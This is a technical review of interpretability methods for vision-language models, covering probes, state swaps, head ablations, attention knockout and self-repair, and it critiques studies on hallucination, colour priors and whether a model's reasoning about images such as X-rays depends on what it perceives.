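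Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, trained probes on every layer of the language model. Their yes-or-no questions included whether a background is black, whether a picture of the word "Spencerian" reads "Spencerlan", and whether a red box on a page surrounds a title. In all three models they tested, the best probe was more accurate than the written answers on every task, and the best layer was often not the final one. The results for Qwen2.5-VL 32B, where chance is 50%, were:

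| | Best probe | Written answer | Gap | Gap after training the model on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8% | 68.0% | 24.8 | 4.3 |
| Reading words | 79.8% | 54.4% | 25.4 | 16.3 |
| Parts of a page | 92.9% | 66.5% | 26.4 | 9.5 |
| Charts | 70.5% | 63.3% | 7.1 | 5.6 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because the probes learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task and the original model had no such training. When Kawasaki and colleagues trained the model on the same tasks, its answers improved, and most of the gap disappeared on two of the four tasks. So a large part of the original gap probably reflects the probes' extra training. The 16-point gap that remains for reading words is better evidence that the model contains information missing from its answers.

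The choice of questions also widened the gaps. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only questions that a smaller Qwen model had got wrong, which removed 78% of the candidates. A larger Qwen model probably shares some of the smaller model's weaknesses, so its answers would look better on ordinary questions.

### Presence, use and expectation

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, or even that the information came from the image. In the word-reading task, for example, the wrong spellings came from the smaller model's mistakes, so a probe could learn that strings such as "Spencerlan" are rarely real words and answer "no" without any information from the image.

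Researchers can check for this by retraining the probe on the same questions with blank images, since any remaining accuracy must come from the text. Training a classifier on the words alone is a similar check. Chandhok and colleagues describe another control, which is to train the probe on shuffled labels. A probe that can learn random labels is flexible enough to succeed whatever the states contain.

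None of these controls would catch a probe that identifies an object and predicts what is usually true of it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, tested this with photographs of 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They turned the photographs grey, evened out the brightness and trained probes to predict the typical colour. On kinds of object that weren't in the training set, the probe on DINOv2-B, a vision encoder trained on images alone, was right 43.8% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. With the colours left in, the probe was right 77.0% of the time.

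A probe that predicts "yellow" may therefore have detected a banana rather than its colour. Chen and colleagues confirmed this with photographs of objects in unusual colours. Probes could still predict an object's typical colour from grey versions of the photographs, but not its colour in the originals. A probe for fluid on chest X-rays could likewise be responding to an enlarged heart, which often occurs with fluid. To find out, researchers need images that differ from the usual pattern, such as X-rays showing an enlarged heart without fluid.

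In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) created such conflicts by pairing, for example, a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked models what was in the image or what the caption said. On one set of everyday photographs, probes recovered both the pictured object and the object in the caption with high accuracy, whichever one the question was about. Another probe detected whether the picture and the caption agreed, with almost perfect accuracy by the last layers. Several models still often answered from the wrong source.

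The answers depended more on which source was prominent. Hua and colleagues sorted the models' final states into clusters and measured whether the clusters matched the pictures or the captions better. The more the clusters favored the source that the question asked about, the more accurate the answers tended to be, with a correlation of 0.94 across models and datasets. A probe can't show which source is more prominent, because it may read faint information as accurately as information that dominates the state. So if a probe finds a shadow in a model's states while the model writes that the lungs are clear, the signal for the shadow may still be weak compared with the rest of the state.

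### Probing for mirages

Researchers can also use probes to look for signs of how a model reached its answer. *Mirage Probes* trains probes to detect whether a model that has been given an image is answering as it would have without one. To label the responses, the study gives the model each question with and without the image. A response with the image counts as mirage-like if it gives the same answer as the response without it, in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word vectors). It counts as genuine if, without the image, the model says it can't answer or is uncertain. The study discards cases in which the model invents an answer without the image but gives a different response with it.

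Mirage-like and genuine responses tend to concern different topics, so a probe meant to tell them apart might learn the topics instead. To prevent this, the study used GPT-4o-mini to reword each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording produced a mirage-like response and another a genuine one, the study paired them. Each pair has the same image and almost the same question.

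The study trained two main kinds of probe on these pairs. The linear probe reads the model's state with the image present. The difference probe reads that state minus the corresponding state with the image absent. The table compares them with a classifier that reads only the words of the response. Chance is 50%.

| | Words only | Linear probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, radiology (VQA-RAD) | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
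| Ovis2.5-2B, academic subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, medical reasoning (MedXpertQA) | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, radiology | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, academic subjects | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, medical reasoning | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The linear probe was 1 to 13 points better than the words alone, so the states seem to contain a modest signal that the wording doesn't explain. Some samples were very small, with only 18 examples for Ovis on medical reasoning. The pairing was essential because without it, the words alone predicted the label 67–82% of the time, better than the linear probe did from the same residual stream.

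The difference probe's much higher scores may be partly circular. Its input and its labels both come from comparing the runs with and without the image. Two nearly identical responses tend to produce similar states, while a response about a missing image produces very different ones. The probe may therefore be detecting the same similarity that defined the labels.

The labels are also only a proxy for whether the model used the image. For example, a model that would report a missing image might still not use an image it is given.

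The study found no signal in the vision encoder or in the layers that connect it to the language model. No probe could have told the members of a matched pair apart there, because the encoder processes the image without the question and gives the same output for both. The lack of a signal in these layers is informative only for the unpaired examples, where the images differ.

*Mirage Probes* proposes that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from associations in the text and makes no use of visual information. In the other, it forms a false image internally and answers as if that image were real. The evidence is that probes worked best on the radiology questions. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions behind mirage-like responses there were impossible for a person to answer without the image, compared with 58% for academic subjects and 50% for medical reasoning. The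 study also measures how much the question's text helps the model:

PHI = log P(correct answer | question) − log P(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

Ovis's Prior Harnessing Index (PHI) averaged 1.20 on academic subjects, meaning the question alone made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On the radiology questions it averaged −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less probable. The argument is that if the text doesn't help, mirages on those questions must come from false images.

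A fixed answering habit would explain the radiology results just as well. Many of those questions need only "yes" or "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" will give the same answer with and without the image, even if it forms no false image. If each group contained one kind of mirage, separating questions by whether they seemed to need the image should also have made the probes more accurate, but it did not.

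If the model forms a false image, it would have to do so at the positions of the question or the answer rather than at the visual tokens, because in these models the image comes before the question. A researcher could train a probe to recognise broken wrists in real X-rays, then look for the same signal at those positions when the X-ray is missing. *Mirage Probes* presents the two kinds as a hypothesis and leaves causal tests, such as swaps and ablations, to later work.

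### Swapping a state

Swapping a model's internal states tests whether the information in them affects its answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used swaps on 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones, where it usually gave the normal number.

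Zhou and colleagues first trained probes to read the count from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They then looked at cases in which the model had given the normal number for an edited picture. In about half of them, a reliable probe in some middle layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, it was 62.5% of cases. They call this pattern "visual ignorance", since the model represents the evidence without using it to decide the answer. (If most edits add one leg, however, a probe could detect that a picture has been edited and add one to the normal number.)

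For the swap, the researchers run the model on the three-legged ostrich and save its state at the last token in one layer. They then run it on the two-legged ostrich, replace the state at the same place with the saved one, and let the later layers continue. The effect is the change in how strongly the model favours "3" over "2":

margin = score of "3" − score of "2"

effect of the swap = margin after the swap − margin in the ordinary run

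Swaps in the early and middle layers had almost no effect. The effect rose from 0.067 at the start of layer 27 to 0.223 at its end, and the attention step accounted for nearly all of that increase. The effect reached 0.301 in the last layer.

The large effect in the last layer was inevitable, because the state at the last token fully determines the answer at that point, so swapping it transfers the whole difference between the two runs. The more useful finding is that the effect appears suddenly, rising from 22% to 74% of the total within a single layer.

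Earlier swaps could have a small effect even if the model uses the information they replace, because every other position in the sequence still comes from the run with the two-legged ostrich. Later attention heads can copy the number two from those positions and override the swapped state. The jump in layer 27 fits this explanation, because attention is the step that brings in information from other positions. The count that probes find early at the last token may be a copy with little influence, and the count that decides the answer may arrive later from other positions.

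Even the full difference of 0.301 multiplies the odds of "3" against "2" by only *e*^0.301, or about 1.35, which is far too little to change most answers. So the extra leg affects the model, but the model's learned bias toward answering "2" for ostriches is much stronger. Someone who saw only the written answers would wrongly conclude that the third leg had no effect.

### The blue strawberry

Colour produces the opposite bias. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed five models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry. The models named the colour in the picture correctly at least 86% of the time, but when asked what colour the object usually is, their accuracy fell to between 18% and 56% because they often gave the colour in the picture instead. When the objects were in their normal colours, the models got over 91% of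 the same questions right.

It isn't clear why models follow their expectations about legs but follow the image about colours. The strength of the visual evidence may explain the difference, since a new colour changes most of an object's surface, while an extra leg changes only a small part of the picture. If so, models that expect healthy lungs should be more likely to overlook a faint shadow on an X-ray than a large one.

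Lietzow and colleagues kept the image the same and swapped states between the two questions. They used only cases in which the model had answered both correctly. Let the margin be the score of the usual colour minus the score of the colour in the picture. The restoration score for a swap is then:

*R* = (margin after the swap − margin before it) / (margin in the run that supplied the state − margin before the swap)

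Suppose the margin is 2 when the question is about strawberries in general and −3 when it is about this one. If swapping a state from the second run into the first lowers the first run's margin to −1, then *R* = (−1 − 2) / (−3 − 2) = 0.6, so the swap has transferred 60% of the difference. A score of 1 means the swap transfers all of it.

Only 2.5–4.8% of attention heads had a clear effect when swapped. Lietzow and colleagues then disabled the heads that transferred the difference. This switched 68–96% of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from stored knowledge instead.

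This is a single dissociation, and it could be a resource artefact, since giving a strawberry's usual colour when shown a blue one was much harder for the models than naming the colour in the image. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads would show whether these particular heads matter.

The choice of heads may also have produced some of the asymmetry. Lietzow and colleagues selected heads that responded to a change in the question, and these may just carry out the instruction in the word "usually". The heads weren't specific to colour, since nearly all of them reappeared in a test with other oddities, such as a cube-shaped watermelon. When the researchers selected heads by changing only the image, disabling those heads changed 1.8–40.6% of the answers about the picture. They suggest that varying the question and the image together could separate heads that respond to the conflict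 from heads that respond to either change alone.

### Two pathways for invented objects

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the source of errors about objects that aren't there. They asked five models whether a picture contains an object that often occurs in similar scenes but is absent from this one. In place of a second picture, they added enough noise to the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance. They then restored the original output of one component at a time and measured:

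indirect effect = margin after restoring the component − margin with noise

Here the margin is the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's score. Liu and colleagues assigned components with a larger effect on correctly answered questions to a "visual grounding pathway", and those with a larger effect on wrongly answered ones to a "hallucination pathway". Each model had 11 to 29 components in the visual grounding pathway and 6 to 30 in the hallucination pathway.

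Restoring a grounding component usually raised the margin on questions that the model answered correctly, but usually lowered it on questions where the model invented an object. Liu and colleagues infer that when the model invents an object, the component no longer represents what is in the image and instead supports the answer the model is predisposed to give.

However, the reversal follows largely from the method. Suppose the margin with noise is 0 and a model invents a fork, so its margin without noise is −2. Any component that helps restore the model's original behaviour must then lower the margin. A component that only passes on whatever the model is about to answer would have a positive effect on correct answers and a negative effect on wrong ones, even if it had nothing to do with vision.

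Liu and colleagues also claim a double dissociation. Reducing the output of hallucination components to a quarter or a half of its normal strength (in one model, only for the ten strongest components) cut the number of invented objects by 40–76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points. Completely disabling the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance. But in four of the five models it also eliminated invented objects, because the damaged models answered "no" to every question and so never reported an object that wasn't there. In those models, damage to either pathway therefore reduced the number of invented objects.

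The comparison also involves different amounts of damage to the two pathways. When Liu and colleagues reduced the grounding components of InternVL3-14B to half strength, the rate of invented objects fell from 20% to 8% and accuracy rose from 87% to 89%, as one would expect from damaging the hallucination pathway instead. This test had only 100 questions, and the effect differed between models, but the result casts doubt on the names of the two pathways. A better test would damage both pathways equally and measure how well each damaged copy of the model tells present objects from absent ones, regardless of its bias towards "yes" or "no".

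### How swaps can mislead

Makelov and colleagues found that swapping part of a state can activate a dormant pathway. Suppose, for example, that a state consists of two numbers. The first is 0 for a picture of a two-legged ostrich and 1 for a three-legged one, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second would change the answer, but it is 0 for both pictures. The states are then (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the model gives the same answer to both.

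Suppose a researcher suspects that the count lies along the diagonal between the two numbers and swaps only that part of the state. The swap changes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This raises the second number and changes the answer, which misleadingly makes the diagonal seem to carry the count to the answer. Neither picture raises the second number by itself. The swap has connected information that the model ignores to a pathway that it wasn't using. This misleading result is called a subspace illusion.

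Swapping the entire state would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged, so full swaps like those of Zhou and colleagues avoid this error. Researchers who want to swap only part of a state can compare the result with that of a full swap. They can also remove that part in an ordinary run. If the model's answers stay the same, the part probably wasn't carrying the information, unless other parts compensated.

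Several explanations can also fit the same swaps. For example, two attention heads might each copy the count to the last token, where either copy is enough. If a researcher adds noise to the image and restores one head, the correct answer returns, so that head looks sufficient, but disabling it in an ordinary run changes nothing, so it also looks unnecessary. The other head gives the same results, so two research groups could describe different pathways and both be consistent with the data.

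Such redundancy is common. When Liu and colleagues restored a whole pathway at once, the effect averaged only 32% of the sum of its components' separate effects. A pathway's boundaries also depend on researchers' choices. In InternVL3-14B, raising the minimum effect size from 0.30 to 0.35 shrank the hallucination pathway from 16 components to 9.

Researchers can test whether stated reasoning depends on perception by checking whether changing what the model represents about the image changes what it writes, even without a unique list of components. Almost all of this evidence concerns single-word answers, which is its main gap. In a written chain of reasoning about an X-ray, researchers would have to make the swap just before the model writes "shadow" or "clear", then check whether the later steps follow the new description. A few studies have started to swap image states while a model is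 writing its answer.

### When the question changes the visual states

Probes and swaps are easiest to interpret if the visual states are a fixed record of the image that the model then uses in processing language. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) found that these states are not fixed when the text comes before the image. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B a question followed by a picture of a few coloured shapes. When the question was what lay to the left of the green square, a probe could predict from each shape's visual tokens whether that shape was the answer. Without the question, or with a description of the shapes in its place, the probe performed at chance.

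This mark of relevance also affects the answers. Song and colleagues calculated the average difference between a shape's visual states when the question was about that shape and when it was not, then added this difference to the states of other shapes. In a picture with one green shape, adding the difference to a blue cross's states led the model to count two green shapes. This worked about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for the other two tasks, much more often than adding a random vector of the same size. Differences calculated from simple shapes also worked on photographs, which makes it less likely that they merely activate a dormant pathway.

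When a prompt told the model to focus on shape, the visual states also represented shape more strongly, moving further in the direction that represents each object's shape. A prompt about colour had the same effect for colour. To test whether such changes matter, Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's visual states partway through the layers, and the model became less confident in the right answer. But freezing stops every later change to those states, so the loss of confidence can't be attributed to the emphasis on shape or colour alone.

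These results make it harder to separate perception from language. If a question about fluid comes before an X-ray, a probe that finds "fluid" in the visual states may be partly detecting the question. Researchers can check for this by showing the same X-ray after a different question. They can also avoid the problem at the visual tokens by putting the image first, although the states at later words will still combine information from the image and the question.

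Written reasoning comes too late to change the visual states of the original image, but it could change those of the crops that some models take as they reason, because each crop enters the sequence after the sentences already written. For example, if a model writes that there is a shadow at the left lung base and then crops that area to check, the sentence could change how it represents the crop. Song and colleagues didn't test this, but researchers could insert the same crop after "there is a shadow" and after "the lung base is clear", and compare the resulting visual states.

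## Disabling attention heads and pathways

A double dissociation between perception and reasoning requires two differently damaged copies of a model. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closest to making these in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They disabled attention heads in six models and measured the damage to eight abilities.

### Lesions for eight functions

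Three of the eight functions mainly involve vision: noticing basic features such as colour and shape, recognising objects and scenes, and recalling what things usually look like. The other five mainly involve language: understanding text, recalling facts, doing maths, making inferences, and making decisions, where the decision is often which answer option fits the earlier steps. GPT-4.1 broke questions from existing benchmarks into short steps, or subquestions, and assigned each to one function. Human annotators then checked them, leaving 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions. For example, one question shows a table of patients and asks for an odds ratio, a measure of how strongly an exposure goes with a disease. Its steps are to read the numbers, recall the formula, calculate, and choose the matching option.

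To find the heads for a function, Jiang and colleagues trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish subquestions for that function from the others. They took the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes and multiplied their outputs by 0.001, which all but silences them. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random heads. Another model judged the answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share it judged correct was:

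| | Random heads disabled | Function's heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Basic visual features | 71% | 13% |
| Maths | 66% | 0% |
| Inference | 85% | 1% |
| Decision-making | 63% | 2% |

The contrast was often weaker in other models. With the chosen heads disabled, InternVL3-8B still answered 69% of the questions about basic visual features correctly, compared with 92% when random heads were disabled. In 11 of the 48 comparisons (six models, eight functions each), the chosen heads were not significantly more important than random ones.

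Jiang and colleagues then disabled the heads for different functions. They report that performance on a function fell significantly more when they disabled its own heads than when they disabled another function's. This result passes the crossover test if, for example, the copy without object-recognition heads is worse at recognising objects than the copy without inference heads, but better at inference. But they state the result for functions in general, not for each pair, so it is less clear that it holds for vision and inference.

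Even a clear crossover would show only that some heads contribute more to vision and others more to inference. The inference questions also included the earlier steps and their answers, so a model that failed to recognise an object could often find its name in the text. The questions can therefore reasonably test whether a model can draw conclusions, but not whether its conclusions normally depend on the image.

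### Damage beyond the intended function

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the functional heads served more than one function, which may be less than chance would produce. If each function's 10% of heads were drawn at random, 57% of all heads would belong to at least one of the eight sets and 19% to at least two, so about a third of the chosen heads would serve several functions. The modest overlap is therefore some evidence that heads specialise, but only by type of question, because that is what the probes detect. A head's output can differ between maths questions and others even if the head does no maths.

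Disabling visual heads also lowered accuracy on later reasoning steps. Jiang and colleagues took subquestions that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had originally answered correctly and had the model work through them again with some heads disabled, using its own earlier answers. Without the heads for recognising objects and scenes, it got 54% of the inference questions and 34% of the maths questions right. Jiang and colleagues see this as a hierarchy in which the early functions support the later ones. But a model that misreads a table can apply the right formula and still give a wrong answer. Supplying the correct earlier answers would show whether disabling the heads had also damaged the maths itself. Disabling the heads for recalling facts reduced maths accuracy to 17%, so the effect wasn't specific to vision.

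The results on outside benchmarks were much less consistent. Jiang and colleagues disabled object-recognition heads for OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, and maths heads for Clevr-Math, which asks for sums about simple scenes:

| | OK-VQA, before and after | Clevr-Math, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54% → 7% | 94% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% → 55% | 70% → 59% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46% → 44% | 20% → 29% |
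| InternVL3-8B | 51% → 53% | 93% → 13% |
| Gemma 3n, smaller | 21% → 18% | 14% → 14% |
| Gemma 3n, larger | 20% → 21% | 14% → 13% |

The paper describes a significant drop across all models, but the visual lesion lowered accuracy by more than three points only in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The Gemma models already had low accuracy on Clevr-Math before the lesion.

The smaller Qwen model may just be fragile. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, disabling the heads for understanding text made a model reply "Your answer here" to a question about a stop sign, apparently copying a placeholder from its instructions. A model that can't produce an answer scores zero on everything, so a score near zero on inference is weak evidence that the lesion removed inference in particular. The cross-function comparison helps, because a lesioned copy that had broken down completely would fail the other functions too.

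Scores also changed greatly with what replaced the disabled output. Besides scaling it to almost zero, Jiang and colleagues tried replacing it with the head's output on a random question for a different function, or with its average over such questions. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct answers was:

| | Near zero | Average from another function | Random question from another function |
|---|---|---|---|
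| Recalling facts | 57% | 10% | 13% |
| Understanding text | 63% | 35% | 36% |
| Maths | 2% | 37% | 17% |
| Inference | 0% | 4% | 14% |

Maths seems to depend on its heads far more than recalling facts does when the heads' outputs are set near zero, but the pattern reverses when the outputs are replaced with averages. The averages came from quite different questions (for recalling facts, from questions about recognising objects), so they may have added a misleading signal as well as removing the right one.

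### Cutting off the image while the model writes

Attention knockout is a narrower kind of damage, because it blocks only the links from chosen positions in the text to the image. Text that the model has already processed keeps whatever it took from the image. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, used this method to find out when Qwen2.5-VL-32B still needs the image as it answers. Their measure is the knockout loss:

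knockout loss = accuracy with the image available − accuracy with the image blocked

When the model answered counting questions directly, blocking the answer's access to the image caused no observed loss in performance, either in computer-drawn scenes or in photographs. Performance did fall when the question's access to the image was blocked in the earlier layers. The model could therefore answer from the image information it had gathered while processing the question.

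When the model answered step by step, however, blocking the image from the start of the answer lowered accuracy by 24–28 percentage points on one set of drawn scenes. Blocking it after 32 tokens had about two thirds as large an effect, and blocking it after 64 tokens had a small effect. The loss disappeared when Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction to reason but made the model answer immediately, so the instruction alone didn't cause it. On the photographs, reasoning gave no advantage even with the image available, and with the image blocked it made the model less accurate than answering directly. Writing out steps can thus make the model depend on the image more than it does when answering directly, probably because it has to describe details that it didn't collect for the question as a whole.

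A two-part task shows when a model stops needing the image. The model first identifies which quarter of the image contains a particular object, such as the only red triangle, and then counts the blue objects in that quarter. Answering the first part correctly, for example with "lower right", does not tell the model how many blue objects are there. When Osaka and colleagues supplied a list of the objects with their colours, blocking the image no longer mattered. A list without the colours did not have the same effect, so adding text is not enough.

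The same was true of text the model wrote itself. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points when the image was blocked just before the model wrote the first colour it needed, and by 0.0 points when the image was blocked once the text contained the colours needed for the count.

Blocking the image might have disrupted the model in some other way, so Osaka and colleagues also swapped image states partway through the answer. They recoloured objects in the picture so that the correct count changed, ran the model on the new picture, and inserted the resulting states at the image positions in every layer. The states at the text positions still came from the original picture. The swap shifted answers towards the new picture's count when made before the colours appeared in the text, but produced no observed shift afterwards. Swapping in states from the same picture changed nothing, and recolouring an object in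 a different quarter caused a drop of only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. The shift therefore reflects what the inserted states represent, not just the disturbance of inserting them.

A model can therefore ignore the image late in its reasoning without harm, because the text already contains what it saw, as Sun and colleagues' results on maths problems also suggested. If a model has already written "a shadow at the left base" because of what the X-ray shows, a researcher who swaps the image states only after that point could wrongly conclude that the reasoning did not depend on perception.

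However, Osaka and colleagues counted a response as having reached the later stage only if it contained the correct colours, or a complete list that implied the correct count. A model that had written the wrong colours might be just as insensitive to the image, and would then have no way to correct itself. They also acknowledge that the model's answer may already have been determined by the later stage, in which case it might not depend on the written colours. The before-and-after results come from one model tested on drawn scenes.

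The model's internal states, as well as its visible text, carry information from the image. Osaka and colleagues replayed the same first 64 tokens of an answer under two conditions, with the question either able or unable to draw on the image, and then blocked the image from the rest of the answer. When the model had originally written those tokens with full access to the image, blocking lowered the score by 6 points if the question could draw on the image and by 14 if it could not. The tokens were identical, so the difference must come from the internal states behind them, which a doctor reading the answer could not see.

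### Two routes from the image to the answer

In these experiments, the model could still answer directly after losing the image, but that doesn't show that it normally answers without using the image. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found two routes in Qwen3-VL-4B. On the direct route, information moves straight from the visual tokens to the last position in the prompt, where the answer begins. On the text-mediated route, it moves first to the words of the question and then to the last position.

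Salazar and colleagues used state swaps to find out which route the model uses. They ran the model on two pictures with the same question but different answers, then inserted the question's states from one run into the other, so that the words carried information about one picture and the visual tokens carried information about the other. When the model had to name an object in a photograph, its answer followed the visual tokens 97% of the time. When it had to say where one object was relative to another, its answer followed the words 91% of the time.

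Knocking out the last position's attention to the image did not lower accuracy at naming objects, even though the swaps had indicated that the model relied on this route. The text-mediated route had evidently taken over. Salazar and colleagues confirmed that it could by replacing each photograph with noise and inserting the question's states from a run with the real photograph. The model still named 82% of the objects correctly. They note that ablations can reveal "what models could do rather than what they normally do".

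The swaps also have a weakness, because a model never ordinarily processes words and visual tokens from two different pictures. The result shows which source the model follows when they conflict, but perhaps not how much each contributes when they agree. The preferred route can also change with the prompt. Object naming relied more on the words when the question listed the possible answers.

Blocking one route from the image to the answer doesn't make a model blind. If a model's reasoning about an X-ray survives when its answer can't draw on the visual tokens, the tokens of the question may still carry information from the X-ray. Blocking the question's tokens from the image lowered accuracy by 35 points on the relative positions of objects in photographs, but by less than 3 points on naming them. A researcher testing whether reasoning depends on perception has to block every route, then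 check with a probe or a forced choice that the information is gone.

### What to put in place of a disabled part

Disabling heads one at a time goes back to Michel and colleagues in 2019. According to the survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), they set the output of each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, to zero and found that most heads contributed very little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. To avoid this problem, other researchers replace the head's output with its average output (mean ablation) or its output on another input (resampling).

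A head's output consists of an average and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zeroing removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the varying part. Later components may rely on the average as a constant, so zeroing a head can disrupt them even if the head carried no information about the particular image.

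Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. Suppose that a component's output is 6 for an X-ray with fluid and 2 for an otherwise identical clear one, so the midpoint is 4. For the X-ray with fluid, the dose of an inserted value *v* is:

dose = (*v* − 4) / 2

The component's own output has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the output for the clear X-ray has a dose of −1. Setting the component to zero gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal for fluid instead of removing it and makes it twice as strong as the signal from the clear X-ray. If three quarters of the X-rays in the dataset show fluid, the average output is 5, and mean ablation gives a dose of +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. With resampling, the dose depends on which X-ray supplies the value.

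The control is to test several doses and see how performance changes between them. When Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three doses, the lines predicted the effects of doses in between with a typical error of 9% of the response range. Researchers who can't construct matched pairs of inputs can at least compare two replacement methods. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared them by disabling the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths. Accuracy on those problems fell by 41 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36 when they were replaced with averages, a difference within the variation between runs. The choice of replacement is therefore unlikely to explain that result, but it could explain much of the difference between maths and factual recall in Jiang and colleagues' data.

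Dose can also mean the number of heads disabled. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) disabled the heads that contributed most to vision in a vision-language model. The share of accurate captions fell from 83% to 81% with 5 heads disabled, 78% with 10 and 66% with 20. With 50 heads disabled, the captions relied heavily on what pictures generally show. Researchers who tested only the 5-head lesion might have concluded that these heads hardly matter, and testing only the 50-head lesion would have missed the gradual decline.

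### When other parts make up the loss

McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that disabling one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a model during training and so might teach it to cope with damage.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect after disabling single heads. If a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the right word, and disabling it lowers that score by only 0.5, the other 1.5 points are self-repair. This happened when many of the heads in later layers were disabled, but the repair was incomplete, so disabling a head usually still had a small effect.

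Self-repair sounds as if other components detect the damage and respond. Ahmad and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, which they tested on four text-only models that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried just over half of each model's effect on the verdict. Some later components normally push against these neurons, and the strength of the push depends on the signal:

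contribution of a later component = *b* + *g* × dose

Here *b* is the component's contribution when the signal is absent, and *g* is fixed. If *b* is 0 and *g* is −2, the component lowers the score of the right verdict by 2 in the undamaged model, where the dose is +1. When a researcher removes the signal, the dose and the contribution both become 0. The score then recovers by 2 points because the component no longer lowers it, although this looks like the component compensating for the damage.

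Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for whole models. If this account is right, self-repair doesn't violate subtractivity, because the later components work exactly as before.

Reduced opposition may not explain all of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve an answer from the text and measured a total repair of 0.97 points in the output score. Components outside the group already known to suppress likely answers contributed 0.51 of those points. Some of these components may be unidentified opponents, but others may be genuine backups.

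Backup heads are hard to find by disabling one head at a time, because disabling a backup has little effect while the main head works. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) demonstrates this with eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of disabling each one alone, a backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After they had disabled the three main heads, the figure rose to 94%. A researcher who disables a shadow-detecting head in a vision-language model and sees no effect should therefore keep it disabled while testing the other heads.

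### Separating a specific loss from general damage

Researchers often measure how selective a lesion is by subtracting the damage to one ability from the damage to another. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tried this on text-only models, looking for parts that affect comprehension (preferring the right word to a particular wrong one) more than production (generating the right word), or the reverse. He built three such indices, and all of them mostly measured how badly the lesion had broken the model. Their correlations with total damage were between −0.88 and −0.97. For damage scores *x* and *y*, the reason is:

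covariance of (*x* − *y*) and (*x* + *y*) = variance of *x* − variance of *y*

The difference between the scores is uncorrelated with their total only if both scores have equal variance. Damage to production varied far more than damage to comprehension, so the largest lesions always looked the most selective.

The two scores also shared a component. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the log-probabilities of the right word, the wrong word and the model's top choice, comprehension is *a* − *b* and production is *a* − *c*, so anything that lowers *a* damages both. Changes in *a* accounted for 57% of the variation in comprehension damage and 96% of the variation in production damage, so the two abilities seemed closely linked whether or not they were. Scoring perception and reasoning by the probability of the same written diagnosis would create the same problem, so the two need different questions with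 different answers.

Disabling random heads is the usual control for general damage, but the random heads have to match the chosen ones in both number and layer. Jiang and colleagues matched only the number. Each of their probes received the average output of the head's whole layer as well as the head's own output, so their method could easily favour heads from a few informative layers. Disabling many heads in one layer may do more harm than disabling the same number across several layers. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, therefore drew its random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. Matching by layer gets harder as more heads are disabled. When the study disabled 512 heads, the chosen heads were the majority in some late layers, so the control set had to include some of them.

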